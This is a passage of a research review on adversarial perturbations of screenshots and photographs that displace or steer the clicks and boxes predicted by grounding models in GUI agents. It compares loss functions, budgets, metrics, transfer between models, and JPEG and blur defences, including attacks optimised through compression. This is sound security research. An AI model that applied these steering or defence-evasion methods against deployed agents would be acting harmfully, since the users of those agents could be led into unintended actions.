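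Targets drawn from real elements vary in size and in distance from the true element. The median target in Ran and Zhao's web screenshots covers 0.385% of the screen, compared with 0.729% on desktops and 1.399% on phones, so comparing phones with websites also means comparing larger targets with smaller ones. The distance between the centres of the true element and the target ranges from 0.02 to 1.21, with the screen's width and height each scaled to 1.

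Ran and Zhao draw each target before the attack and use the same target for every method and both models, which makes the comparison between methods fair even though the targets vary. They also break down success by size and distance, so researchers who use a different set of targets can compare results on similar ones.

The success rate of an untargeted attack depends on the size of the true element, so a benchmark with smaller elements will tend to give higher rates for the same displacement.

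### Answers that contain no location

An attack can damage a model's output so badly that the parser finds no coordinates in it. Ran and Zhao count such an answer as an untargeted success and a targeted failure, and they exclude tasks where the model's answer on the original screenshot already can't be parsed. Ordinary benchmarks such as *FORUM* (2026), which evaluates models on unperturbed photographs, similarly count a prediction as wrong if it doesn't parse into a valid box.

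Suppose one of the five new errors in the ten-query example is an unreadable answer. The clean-correct rate is 62.5% (5 of 8) if that answer counts as a success, 50% (4 of 8) if it counts as a failure, and 57% (4 of 7) if the researchers drop the query. Counting unreadable answers as successes fits the definition of an untargeted attack, but an attack that turns every answer into gibberish would then score 100% without causing a single wrong click.

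For this reason, the number of unreadable answers should appear next to the success rate. Ran and Zhao's experiments produced only 5 unreadable answers in 13,164 untargeted outputs and 1 in 6,280 targeted ones, so their success rates reflect real clicks, and any of the three rules would have given nearly the same result.

### Pooling and averaging

Researchers usually test several groups of queries and then report one overall figure. Ran and Zhao divide the total number of successes by the total number of queries. Zhao and colleagues average the success rates of six groups, text and icons on each of three platforms, so a group with 140 queries counts as much as one with 290.

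Pooling Zhao and colleagues' results, instead of taking a plain mean across groups, changes the figures noticeably. The clean accuracy of OS-Atlas at high resolution rises from 82.33% to 83.96%, close to the 84.20% that Ran and Zhao report for the same model and benchmark. The relative drop in accuracy under the untargeted attack shrinks from 59.00% to 55.43% for OS-Atlas and from 41.32% to 37.68% for UGround. The attack worked best on desktop icons, the smallest group, which counts as much as the larger groups in a plain mean.

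Both the pooled success rate and the plain mean across kinds of interface are defensible. The pooled rate is the chance that an attack succeeds on a randomly chosen query from the benchmark, and the plain mean weights each kind equally. Comparing one paper's pooled rate with another's mean can mislead, because the choice of average alone can produce a difference of three or four points.

### Which output to score

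Teacher forcing gives the attacker a loss with useful gradients, but measuring success from the same calculation can overstate it. Ran and Zhao's place-weighted attack on OS-Atlas failed in 424 of 769 attempts. In those failures, the soft click computed with the target answer as a reference was a median of 0.019 from the target's centre, while the clicks that the model generated on its own were a median of 0.494 away. A distance of 0.019 is close enough to hit a square target of median size, so a score based on the soft click would have counted many of these failures as hits.

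On UGround, the soft click was further off in failed attempts, at a median of 0.072. Scoring the teacher-forced output would therefore have overstated the attack's success more on OS-Atlas than on UGround, and could have distorted both success rates and the comparison between the two models. Ran and Zhao avoid this by scoring only freely generated answers.

The number of attempts per query also affects the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues include the rule for combining attempts in the definition of a success rate, because the chance of succeeding on one try differs from the chance of succeeding at least once in many tries. Yang and colleagues allow up to five rounds of three proposals and count a task as a success if any proposal makes the model miss. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of fifteen would succeed in 79% of cases. Real attempts on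 the same screenshot are not independent, so this figure only illustrates the size of the effect.

### Distance as a graded measure

All of these rates reduce a location to a yes or no. A distance keeps more information and can distinguish an attack that moves clicks just past the edge of a button from one that moves them across the screen. The simplest version is the distance from the click to the centre of the true element, but this can overstate the error on large elements. A correct click near the end of a long search bar can be much further from the bar's centre than a click that misses a small icon is from the icon's centre.

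*Where Not to Learn* (2026) uses a measure without this fault. Its distance error is zero anywhere inside the box and otherwise the shortest distance to the box's edge:

$$d(r, B) = \min_{b \in B} \|r - b\|_2$$

B is the ground-truth region for an untargeted attack, where a larger distance means more displacement, and the target region for a targeted attack, where a smaller distance means a more accurate attack. In Ran and Zhao's experiments, clicks from failed targeted attacks landed a median of 0.417 from the nearest part of the target on OS-Atlas and 0.424 on UGround, so they were not near misses by this measure either.

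A larger displacement does not mean a stronger attack. Yang and colleagues tested random icons and icons optimised against the target model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. At the first success, the click landed a mean of 696 pixels from the centre of the true element with random icons and 432 pixels with optimised icons, but the optimised icons succeeded more than four times as often. Their distance is shorter because they sit close to the true element and the model clicks on them.

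These averages also cover only successful attempts, and the methods succeeded on different tasks. A few very long jumps dominate the means. The medians, 254 and 211 pixels, are much closer together than the means are.

Units also cause confusion because a distance in pixels depends on the screenshot's resolution. Scaling width and height to 1 removes that dependence, but then a distance of 0.1 on a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel display is 192 pixels horizontally and 108 vertically. An unreadable answer has no distance, so researchers must either leave it out or assign it an arbitrary value.

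Distance also has little to do with harm. A click that moves 30 pixels from "Save" to "Delete" does more damage than one that moves 800 pixels onto an empty background. Distance helps explain how an attack succeeds or fails, but it cannot replace a count of where the clicks land.

### What a comparable report must state

Most of the rates above can be calculated from one small table of counts, similar to the one for the ten queries. Each answer is correct, on target, elsewhere or unreadable before the attack, and falls into one of the same four categories after it. The resulting sixteen counts for each model and group of queries are enough to calculate the accuracy left, the relative drop, the clean-correct rate, the targeted rate with any denominator, and the clean baseline, whether pooled or averaged. A single percentage cannot be converted into the others. For example, someone who knows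 only that the relative drop was 50% cannot work out that 62.5% of the correct answers became wrong.

Counts of successful attacks are meaningful only alongside the test used to decide success. Authors need to state the IoU threshold or click rule, and how they treat borders and any overlap between the target and the true element. For targeted attacks, they also need to describe how they chose the targets, report the spread of target sizes and distances, and use the same targets for every method they compare.

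Two attacks with the same success count may have had very different resources. Alongside the result, authors should report the perturbation budget, the number of optimisation steps, the number of attempts per query, the image resolution and the attacker's access to the model, and confirm that the model generated its answers freely. Where attacks involve decoys or several steps, they should also count misses separately from clicks on the decoy, and single wrong clicks separately from failed tasks.

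## First experiments on photographs and screenshots

At an ICLR workshop in 2024, Gao and colleagues presented what they believed to be the first adversarial attacks on grounding in multimodal language models. Zhao and colleagues applied the same kinds of loss to screenshots at a CVPR workshop in 2025. Both groups ran PGD for 100 steps with a budget of 16. Their untargeted attacks seriously impaired every model, but the success rates of their targeted attacks ranged from 0.43% to 76.33%.

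### MiniGPT-v2 on photographs

Gao and colleagues attacked the seven-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-v2, using photographs from RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg. The model outputs a bounding box as four whole numbers between 0 and 100. In one example from *MiniGPT-v2* (2023), the box for a crepe is 38, 51, 90, 78.

The table gives their results in percent. Strong attacks have low values in the first three numeric columns and high values in the last three.

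| Pictures | Right, no attack | Right, embedding attack | Right, likelihood attack | On target, exclusive | On target, permuted, no attack | On target, permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO, validation | 84.96 | 29.58 | 43.60 | 62.12 | 5.69 | 27.87 |
| RefCOCO, test A | 89.39 | 35.60 | 49.60 | 63.94 | 5.17 | 30.26 |
| RefCOCO, test B | 82.15 | 19.23 | 36.58 | 60.98 | 7.43 | 29.37 |
| RefCOCO+, validation | 76.22 | 21.86 | 36.18 | 61.93 | 10.65 | 29.91 |
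| RefCOCO+, test A | 82.57 | 27.78 | 42.42 | 62.90 | 7.87 | 30.66 |
| RefCOCO+, test B | 70.30 | 12.64 | 28.65 | 61.11 | 14.10 | 33.22 |
| RefCOCOg, validation | 81.61 | 19.28 | 36.74 | 60.96 | 10.09 | 30.12 |
| RefCOCOg, test | 82.01 | 19.91 | 37.41 | 60.77 | 10.15 | 29.69 |
| Mean | 81.15 | 23.24 | 38.90 | 61.84 | 8.89 | 30.14 |

The embedding attack, which pushes the image embeddings away from their original values, cut average accuracy from 81.15% to 23.24%. The paper's text gives an average of 33.90% for the likelihood attack, which makes the text of the correct box improbable, but that attack's eight individual results average 38.90%, so 33.90% is probably a misprint. The embedding attack lowered accuracy by at least 14 percentage points more than the likelihood attack on every set of pictures.

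Gao and colleagues suggest that the embedding attack does better because it disrupts the image features directly, while the likelihood attack mainly affects text generation. This explanation is incomplete because both attacks change only the pixels, and the likelihood attack can affect the text only by changing the same image features.

The exclusive attack suggests that the untargeted likelihood loss is at fault instead. This attack also changes the probability of text, but it does so by raising the probability of one fixed box in the top left corner. It put 61.84% of predictions there, against 0.13% on unperturbed images. Almost no phrase refers to an object in that corner, so nearly all of these predictions are wrong. The untargeted likelihood attack, whose only aim was to cause wrong predictions, made 61.10% of them wrong. The exclusive attack therefore caused about as many errors, even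 without counting its predictions that landed outside the corner. Changing the text's probabilities can displace many boxes, but the untargeted loss may be a poor way to do it, because an attacker can keep improving that loss by making a single digit less and less probable.

Encoder-only attacks also work on ReCLIP, a very different grounding system that locates objects with the image encoder CLIP. With a budget of only 2/255, Mei and colleagues reduced its accuracy on RefCOCO's validation images from 48.2% to 27.1%. Two older methods with the same budget reduced it to 28.9% and 34.5%. ReCLIP doesn't use a language model to generate coordinates, though, so changes in the embeddings affect its output more directly than they would MiniGPT-v2's.

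### Discounting the permuted attack

The permuted attack, which is meant to make MiniGPT-v2 return the box of the next object in the photograph, scored 30.14%. The model already returned that box for 8.89% of phrases without any attack, so the gain is 21.25 points. The exclusive attack's raw score is about twice that of the permuted attack, and its gain is nearly three times as large.

Subtracting the baseline also changes how the datasets rank. RefCOCO+ test B has the highest raw score, 33.22%, but the smallest gain, 19.1 points, because the model returned the target on 14.1% of those phrases even without the attack. The largest gain, 25.1 points, is on RefCOCO test A, where the model was most accurate before the attack.

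A baseline of 8.89% is large for a model that gets only about 19% of phrases wrong, probably because there are few objects to choose from. *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) counts 7,596 annotated objects in the 3,000 validation and test pictures of RefCOCO, or about 2.5 per picture. A model that picks the wrong annotated object will often pick the "next" one by accident.

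Some accidental hits may be correct answers to badly labelled questions. Chen and colleagues checked the annotations by hand and found errors in 14% of RefCOCO, 24% of RefCOCO+ and 5% of RefCOCOg. If a phrase describes the neighbouring object rather than the labelled one, a model that returns the neighbour is right, but the permuted test counts its answer as a hit. Labelling errors probably explain only a small part of the baseline. Removing the faulty questions raised the accuracy of the models they retested by 1.6 to 3.1 points, and RefCOCOg has a baseline of about 10% despite having the lowest error rate.

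RefCOCOg averages slightly under two annotated objects per picture, so some pictures must have only one. In those pictures, the permuted formula returns the object's own box as the target, and an ordinary correct answer would count as a successful attack. Gao and colleagues do not mention whether they excluded such pictures, but the low baseline shows that they can't have included many.

Gao and colleagues give two explanations for the permuted attack's difficulty, target size and target position, but size doesn't fit the data. The corner box covers 4% of the photograph. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Resolution Routing for Efficient Egocentric Grounding*, class an object as large if its box covers at least 5% of the image. About 97% of the objects in the RefCOCO family meet that threshold, so nearly every permuted target is bigger than the corner box.

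Their point about position is more plausible. On MiniGPT-v2's scale, a corner box with the photograph's proportions is 0, 0, 20, 20, a short string that stays the same for every phrase and picture. The permuted attack needs a different string each time, usually with more digits. The corner attack's success rate also varied little, from 60.77% to 63.94%, although the model's accuracy before the attack ranged from 70.30% to 89.39%.

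### Three models on screenshots

Zhao and colleagues tested SeeClick, OS-Atlas-Base-7B and UGround-V1-7B on ScreenSpot-v2. Their untargeted attack is the embedding attack, which needs only the vision encoder. Their targeted attack uses the whole model to steer the click into a corner region covering 0.04% of the screen. They chose a region smaller than most icons and text to make the test meaningful.

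The paper tests the attacks at two resolutions and gives the lower one as 256 × 784 pixels. This is a limit on the image's total number of pixels, 200,704, not its dimensions. OS-Atlas and UGround turn each square of 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 pixels, into one visual token, so the limit allows 256 tokens. It equals the area of a 448 × 448 image, the size SeeClick works with. Under this limit, a 1,920 × 1,080 screenshot shrinks to about 597 × 336, and an icon 20 pixels wide shrinks to about 6. The paper gives no pixel count for the higher resolution.

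| Model | Resolution | Accuracy before attack | Relative drop, untargeted | Accuracy left | On target, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas | High | 82.33% | 59.00% | 34.7% | 0.43% |
| UGround | High | 86.81% | 41.32% | 51.7% | 9.85% |
| SeeClick | Low | 52.07% | 72.73% | 13.3% | 76.33% |
| OS-Atlas | Low | 44.85% | 63.37% | 17.6% | 3.66% |
| UGround | Low | 70.20% | 70.90% | 21.4% | 23.30% |

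All figures are unweighted means over the six groups of queries. The paper doesn't report accuracy after the attack, but it can be calculated from each group's accuracy before the attack and its relative drop.

The untargeted results at high resolution look reliable. Ran and Zhao later ran the embedding attack on OS-Atlas and UGround and measured success rates of 58.45% and 42.21%, close to these figures. The attack also does far more damage than ordinary image defects. Zhao and colleagues tried Gaussian noise, blur, colour changes and contrast changes, and the largest drop was 5.27%, for OS-Atlas under blur. This is only a rough control, however, because they did not match the strength of these defects to the attack's budget.

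The group percentages for the targeted attack on OS-Atlas at high resolution correspond to only five hits in 1,272 attempts. Zhao and colleagues do not report how often the models click the corner of an unperturbed screenshot, so the attack may not have caused all five hits.

### What lower resolution changes

Zhao and colleagues conclude that attacks succeed much more often at low resolution. This holds for UGround in both relative and absolute terms. Its relative drop in accuracy rises from 41.32% to 70.90%, and its absolute drop rises from 35.1 to 48.8 percentage points.

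The results for OS-Atlas are less clear. Its relative drop in accuracy rises only from 59.00% to 63.37%, while its absolute drop falls from 47.7 to 27.3 points. The absolute drop is smaller because shrinking the screenshots already lowers accuracy by 37.5 points before any attack. Someone who can make an agent work from small screenshots can therefore greatly reduce OS-Atlas's accuracy without computing a gradient.

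On the smaller images, targeted success rises from 9.85% to 23.30% on UGround and from 0.43% to 3.66% on OS-Atlas. This is slightly surprising, since a smaller image has fewer pixel values for the attacker to change. The lower success at high resolution was apparently not due to having too few pixel values to change.

A simple explanation is that small elements become hard to read, so the correct answer has less support in the image and another answer can more easily replace it. The difference between text and icons points the same way. The models always found icons harder than text on unperturbed screenshots, and in 14 of 15 comparisons within a platform, the targeted attack succeeded more often on icons. (Three of those comparisons involve OS-Atlas at high resolution, where the counts are tiny.)

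But legibility can't explain all of the results. At high resolution, UGround correctly located 94.85% of desktop text and 78.33% of web icons, yet the attack moved its predictions to the corner more often for desktop text (13.92%) than for web icons (6.40%).

### The SeeClick puzzle

SeeClick's targeted rate (76.33%) is higher than its untargeted rate (72.73%). This seems impossible, because a click in the corner also counts as a miss unless the requested element is there.

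But the untargeted rate is a relative drop in accuracy, while the targeted rate is a share of all predictions. The untargeted rate for web icons is 56.53%, which can't be a drop in percentage points because SeeClick located only 22.66% of web icons before the attack.

Applying the relative drop of 72.73% to the average accuracy of 52.07% leaves about 14%, so about 86% of all predictions were wrong after the untargeted attack. Calculating this separately for each group and then averaging gives 86.7%. Measured as shares of all predictions, misses outnumber targeted hits, so the untargeted attack no longer appears less successful than the targeted one.

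The percentages also convert back into whole numbers of queries, which shows where the misses came from:

| Group | Queries | Wrong before attack | Wrong after untargeted attack | On target after targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone text | 290 | 62 | 208 | 103 |
| Phone icons | 211 | 108 | 187 | 113 |
| Desktop text | 194 | 52 | 175 | 175 |
| Desktop icons | 140 | 99 | 129 | 134 |
| Web text | 234 | 94 | 205 | 215 |
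| Web icons | 203 | 157 | 183 | 185 |
| All | 1,272 | 572 | 1,087 | 925 |

More than half of the 1,087 wrong answers were on queries that SeeClick already got wrong. On web icons, the untargeted attack raised errors only from 157 to 183.

In three groups, the targeted attack still succeeded slightly more often than the untargeted one. It sent 134 desktop icon queries to the corner, while the untargeted attack made only 129 go wrong, and the same happened with web text and web icons. This is possible even though the targeted goal is stricter, because the two columns come from different perturbations, computed with different access to the model. On these groups, an attacker with full access who only wanted SeeClick to miss would have done better by aiming at the corner, much as with the likelihood attack on MiniGPT-v2.

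### How much harder is steering?

Across the two studies, the embedding attack left between 48% and 87% of all predictions wrong. Targeted attacks on the same models hit their targets between 0.43% and 76.33% of the time. Only the untargeted attack worked everywhere, which fits the view that targeted attacks are harder, but the gap varies too much for either study to support a general figure.

Gao and colleagues' untargeted and targeted likelihood attacks provide the fairest comparison because they use the same model, access and kind of loss. The untargeted version made 61.10% of boxes wrong. The targeted version put 61.84% on a fixed corner and 30.14% on another object. On this evidence, moving the box to a fixed corner was no harder than displacing it with that loss, but moving it to another object was considerably harder.

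In Zhao and colleagues' study, the targeted and untargeted attacks differ in the attacker's access and the loss as well as the goal. The targeted attack has access to the whole model but still does far worse than the untargeted attack on OS-Atlas and UGround. The extra access therefore can't explain the gap on these two models, and may have narrowed it.

The choice of target could explain much of it. Zhao and colleagues' corner region is about a fiftieth the size of the average ScreenSpot element, which covers 2.01% of the screen according to *ScreenSpot-Pro*. But size may matter less than the corner's position, or the fact that it is often empty. When the targets were real elements, Ran and Zhao's version of the likelihood attack reached 13.13% on OS-Atlas and 15.61% on UGround, and it did no worse on the smallest elements than on the largest.

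Zhao and colleagues suspect that OS-Atlas is harder to steer because it outputs boxes. But MiniGPT-v2 also outputs boxes, and the exclusive attack succeeded on it more than 60% of the time under the stricter IoU test. A box format alone therefore does not make a model hard to steer, although it may when the target is tiny.

The coordinate format may also have helped the attack on SeeClick. SeeClick writes each coordinate as a fraction with two decimals, so the centre of the corner region is (0.01, 0.01), which is as long as any other answer. On UGround's scale the centre is (10, 10), so the model has to stop after two digits where it would usually write three. If it adds another digit, the click leaves the region. SeeClick also builds on an older base model, Qwen-VL, while OS-Atlas and UGround build on Qwen2-VL. Either difference could explain why, at the same low resolution, the attack hit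 the corner 76.33% of the time on SeeClick and 23.30% on UGround.

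## The two goals compared under one optimiser

In the first experiments, Zhao and colleagues changed the attacker's access and the loss along with the goal, so the results could not show how much harder it is to steer a click to a chosen target than to displace it from the correct one. Ran and Zhao varied only the loss and the goal, and tried each loss for both goals. The loss that displaced the most clicks was one of the worst at steering them.

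### One procedure, four losses

The two models are OS-Atlas-Base-7B, which outputs boxes, and UGround-V1-7B, which outputs points. The displacement figures cover 1,071 ScreenSpot-v2 tasks for OS-Atlas and 1,123 for UGround. The steering figures cover 769 tasks for OS-Atlas and 801 for UGround, and every loss uses the same on-screen element as its target.

Each attack is PGD with the usual 100 steps and budget of 16. The first loss is the cross-entropy of the whole answer, including words and punctuation. The second covers only the coordinate digits and weights them equally, and the third weights them by place value. The fourth is the squared distance between the soft click and a reference point. The attack displaces a click by raising the loss for the true location and steers it by lowering the loss for the target. The embedding attack has no target location, so it appears only in the displacement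 columns. All figures are percentages of the tasks the model gets right on clean images.

| Loss | Displaced, OS-Atlas | Displaced, UGround | Steered, OS-Atlas | Steered, UGround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 58.45 | 42.21 | – | – |
| Whole answer | 37.91 | 27.07 | 13.13 | 15.61 |
| Digits, equal weights | 43.88 | 26.98 | 35.24 | 50.69 |
| Digits, place weights | 62.65 | 53.87 | 44.86 | 62.67 |
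| Soft-click distance | 75.07 | 72.93 | 15.73 | 27.59 |

Soft-click distance is the best loss for displacement on both models but ranks third of four for steering. On OS-Atlas it steered 121 clicks to the target, compared with 101 for the whole-answer loss, a difference that could be chance. The place-weighted loss is the best for steering and second best for displacement, so an attacker who had to use one loss for both goals would choose it.

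As on photographs, embedding distance displaced more predictions than the plain likelihood loss. But on both models, the likelihood loss displaced more than embedding distance did once it covered only the digits and weighted them by place value. The plain version was apparently weaker because it put weight on the wrong tokens.

Place weights account for only part of the improvement in steering. Switching from a loss on the whole answer to one on equally weighted digits adds 22.1 percentage points on OS-Atlas and 35.1 on UGround, and place weights add another 9.6 and 12.0. The first gain is surprisingly large for UGround, whose answer is little more than two numbers in parentheses. Besides dropping the punctuation, the digit losses compare the target digit with only the nine other digits, whereas the whole-answer loss compares it with the entire vocabulary. Ran and Zhao did not test these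 two changes separately, so it is unclear which matters.

With equally weighted digits, the targeted attack steered 50.69% of UGround's clicks to the target, but the untargeted attack moved only 26.98% off the correct element. The difference in task sets can't explain this, because the targeted attack produced 406 hits in 801 tasks, while the untargeted one produced 303 misses in 1,123 tasks that include the same 801. Since the targets never overlap the correct element, each of the 406 hits is also a miss. With this loss, an attacker who only wanted UGround to miss would therefore have done better by aiming at a random button.

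The paradox disappears when each goal is optimised with its best loss. The success rate for displacement is then 30 points higher than for steering on OS-Atlas and 10 points higher on UGround. These gaps are the fairest available estimate of how much harder steering is. The gap is three times as large on OS-Atlas as on UGround, although the two models are the same size.

### What happens to the digits

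The reversed soft-click loss moves the soft click towards the target, as designed. Even when attacks using it failed, the soft click typically ended less than half as far from the target's centre as it did after failed attacks with equally weighted digits. But the digit loss hit the target about twice as often as the soft-click loss on both models.

The attacks differ in how probable they make the target digits. In the median failure on OS-Atlas, the target digits had a place-weighted probability under teacher forcing of 0.300 after the soft-click attack and 0.702 after the equal-weight attack. On UGround, the figures were 0.150 and 0.414. The soft click had reached roughly the right place by averaging wrong digits.

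The place-weighted loss brought the soft click about as close to the target as the loss that minimises that distance directly. Making the right digits probable also puts their average in the right place, but the average can be in the right place without the right digits being probable.

Place weights made the hundreds digits in the generated text match the target more often than equal weights did. The share that matched rose from 48.0% to 58.0% on OS-Atlas and from 62.9% to 76.6% on UGround. These gains of 10.0 and 13.7 points are close to the gains in targeted success, 9.6 and 12.0 points. The less certain ones digits seem to have done little to weaken the attack.

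Ran and Zhao report these measurements only for targeted attacks, so we have to infer the explanation for displacement from the success rates. Going from equal weights to soft-click distance adds 31 points on OS-Atlas and 46 on UGround. Place weights alone provide about 60% of that improvement on each model, so much of the soft click's advantage probably comes from concentrating on the hundreds digit. The rest may come from giving more weight to changing a 5 to a 9 than to a 6, which no cross-entropy loss does.

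The type of interface also matters. Soft-click distance displaced about 64% of clicks on phone screens on both models, compared with 78% to 85% on desktops and websites. Annotated elements on phones tend to be larger, so a click usually has to move further to leave one. Steering succeeded least often on phones for OS-Atlas (37.28%) but most often on phones for UGround (66.76%).

The attack redirected requests for icons more often than requests for text (54.0% versus 39.0% on OS-Atlas, and 65.0% versus 61.1% on UGround). Zhao and colleagues' corner attack also succeeded more often on icons.

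### Budget, steps and the choice of target

Ran and Zhao repeated the attacks with smaller budgets on fixed subsets of 300 tasks. The table gives the success rate of the best loss for each goal.

| Goal and model | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displace, OS-Atlas | 54.62% | 69.88% | 75.90% |
| Displace, UGround | 54.34% | 64.53% | 74.72% |
| Steer, OS-Atlas | 24.91% | 40.15% | 46.47% |
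| Steer, UGround | 34.67% | 55.84% | 66.06% |

Steering depends more on the budget than displacement does. With a quarter of the full budget, the attack kept about 72% of its displacement success but only 53% of its steering success. Even so, the choice of loss mattered more than the budget. With a budget of 16, the whole-answer loss steered 13.75% of clicks on OS-Atlas and 17.15% on UGround, while the place-weighted loss steered about twice as many with a budget of only 4.

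The better losses also work faster. On both models and for both goals, they matched the 100-step result of the strongest earlier method within 10 to 30 steps. On UGround, ten steps with soft-click distance displaced 42.48% of clicks, slightly more than 100 steps with embedding distance. Studies that relied on the older losses therefore understated how vulnerable these models are, and running more steps within the usual range would not have corrected this.

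Success at steering depended little on the target's size but fell for the most distant targets. One likely reason is that a nearby target often shares a hundreds digit with the true location. Moving a click from (512, 320) to (570, 380) changes neither hundreds digit, while moving it to (912, 720) changes both.

### Why the 2025 figures were lower

The whole-answer loss is essentially the targeted objective that Zhao and colleagues used in 2025. It steered 13.13% of OS-Atlas's clicks and 15.61% of UGround's here, against 0.43% and 9.85% in their high-resolution tests. The models, benchmark, budget and number of steps were the same, but the protocols differed in several other ways:

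| | Zhao and colleagues | Ran and Zhao |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Top left corner for every task | A random annotated element |
| Target area | 0.04% of the screen | Median 0.8% |
| Tasks counted | All 1,272 | Correct before the attack, with a second element to aim at |
| Overall figure | Plain mean of six groups | All successes divided by all tasks |

The scoring explains very little. Zhao and colleagues' group percentages correspond to five hits on OS-Atlas and 106 on UGround. Even if every hit came on a task the model had answered correctly before the attack, the pooled rates on those tasks would be only about 0.5% and 9.5%. Resolution is also an unlikely explanation, because OS-Atlas had almost the same accuracy on clean screenshots in both studies.

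The most likely remaining explanation is the target. Its size may matter, but Ran and Zhao's results can't show whether it does, because even the smallest quarter of their targets includes some nearly nine times the area of the corner. The corner's unusually short coordinates could also matter, and OS-Atlas has to get four coordinates right while UGround needs only two. This fits the results, since the later study's rate is about thirty times the earlier one on OS-Atlas but only 1.6 times on UGround.

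Another possible cause, which would affect only OS-Atlas, is the format of the target text. OS-Atlas repeats the instruction before its box, and Ran and Zhao included that instruction in their target text. Zhao and colleagues do not specify whether they did the same. If their target text contained only the box, their attack was optimising for an answer that begins differently from anything OS-Atlas normally writes. Running Ran and Zhao's code with the corner as the target would show how much of the gap comes from the target itself.

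### From one model to another

So far the attacker has had full access to the model under attack. To test the attack without that access, Ran and Zhao gave the images they had optimised on one model to the other, with no further changes.

| Goal and loss | Made on OS-Atlas, tested on UGround | Made on UGround, tested on OS-Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Displace, soft-click distance | 17.01% | 38.56% |
| Displace, embedding distance | 14.16% | 54.72% |
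| Steer, place weights | 3.37% | 8.71% |
| Steer, whole answer | 1.75% | 4.16% |

Steering success falls almost to zero. The place-weighted loss still does about twice as well as the whole-answer loss, but it gets only 27 hits on UGround and 67 on OS-Atlas.

Displacement transfers between models better than targeting does, and from UGround to OS-Atlas the ranking of the losses reverses. Embedding images made on UGround displaced 54.72% of OS-Atlas's clicks, nearly as many as images made on OS-Atlas itself (58.45%) and more than the 42.21% they displaced on UGround. Soft-click distance uses the whole model, so its perturbations may depend on details of UGround's language model that OS-Atlas doesn't share.

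The asymmetry is harder to explain. The two models' vision encoders or image processing must differ, because with identical encoders and images received at the same size, embedding images made on either model would be interchangeable. Those made on OS-Atlas would then displace about 42% of UGround's clicks, not the observed 14%. OS-Atlas also seems easier to disturb.

Weak transfer is a known problem for attacks on vision-language models. In *OT-Attack*, Han, Jia and colleagues (2023) studied models that match images with captions and attributed weak transfer to overfitting to the source model. They argue that each optimisation step reinforces changes in the regions the source model relies on and barely alters the rest of the image. A second model that relies on other regions therefore receives an almost clean image.

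There is some direct evidence that models rely on different image regions. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared the 20% of image patches that mattered most to various encoders and to the chatbot model LLaVA. The overlap (IoU) between LLaVA's patches and those of one large CLIP encoder was 0.112, no better than the roughly 0.111 expected by chance. Patches chosen for their relevance to a caption of the image overlapped more with LLaVA's, at 0.223, and the paper's attack concentrates its perturbation on such patches to improve transfer.

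Targeted attacks can transfer well between closely related models. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, attacked agents that choose one of five products in an online shop. The attacker alters only one product's photo, by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, so that the model's attention concentrates on it. Averaged over four open models, agents chose that product 83.7% of the time, against 20.7% with the original photo. On three of four fine-tuned versions of the attacked models, success rates stayed within 2.6 points of the original. On the fourth, Cosmos-Reason2, success fell by 37 to 46 points. On two proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano, the success rate was within a few points of the rate for unaltered photos.

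Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, found a similar divide. The agents they tested choose from a list of labelled page elements, and the attacker alters the image in one of them. The attack succeeded 81.2% to 93.5% of the time on models from the same lineage as the source model, and 4.5% to 23.8% of the time on models with a different architecture.

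By this standard, OS-Atlas and UGround should have been good candidates for transfer, because both build on Qwen2-VL. Their different answer formats may explain why they weren't. In the shop and web-agent experiments, the source and the victim choose among the same few candidates and answer in the same form. A targeted attack on OS-Atlas instead optimises the four numbers of a box that follows a repeated instruction, while UGround receives a differently worded prompt and outputs only a point. Extensive fine-tuning may also have made the two models less similar, as it seems to have done with Cosmos-Reason2. Two grounding models with the same base and output format would make a cleaner test.

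Faint perturbations transfer less well between models than visible decoys do. The icons that Yang and colleagues pasted into screenshots worked almost equally well on models they were not designed for.

### Compression, blur and attackers who expect them

An agent's developer can process every screenshot before the model receives it. Ran and Zhao tested JPEG compression at quality 75 and a slight Gaussian blur on images they had optimised without either.

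| Model and processing | Correct, clean screenshots | Displaced | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas, none | 84.20% | 75.07% | 44.86% |
| OS-Atlas, JPEG | 79.25% | 19.61% | 4.55% |
| OS-Atlas, blur | 80.82% | 20.92% | 3.12% |
| UGround, none | 88.29% | 72.93% | 62.67% |
| UGround, JPEG | 87.50% | 16.83% | 3.75% |
| UGround, blur | 87.66% | 13.09% | 2.25% |

Both kinds of processing nearly eliminate steering but leave noticeable displacement, some of which comes from the processing itself. JPEG compression alone reduced OS-Atlas's correct answers on clean screenshots by 63, and the compressed attack images displaced 210 clicks, so up to about 30% of those misses might have happened anyway. For UGround, compression reduced correct answers by only ten. Compression damage can easily push a click off a button but is unlikely to move it onto the particular button an attacker chose, so the targeted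 rate is a better measure of how much of the attack has survived.

JPEG works as a defence because it discards small differences. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, expresses each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. A faint perturbation may disappear in the rounding. An attacker who expects this can include the compression in the optimisation. Rounding has no useful gradient, but the attacker can compress the image when computing the loss and ignore the rounding when computing the gradient.

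Ran and Zhao did not test such an attacker and state that their results do not establish robustness against one. Evidence from related tasks suggests that much of the protection would be lost. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in Seip and Hein's shop, JPEG compression at quality 75 cut the attack's success on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%, but optimising the attack through the compression raised it to 53.3%.

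Lin and colleagues built a similar shop with five products and allowed the attacker to change one photo by up to 64, which is plainly visible. With JPEG compression at quality 60 as the defence, an agent using Qwen3-VL-8B chose the right product on 40.0% of the attacked pages when the attacker did not know about the compression, and on 8.3% when the attacker did.

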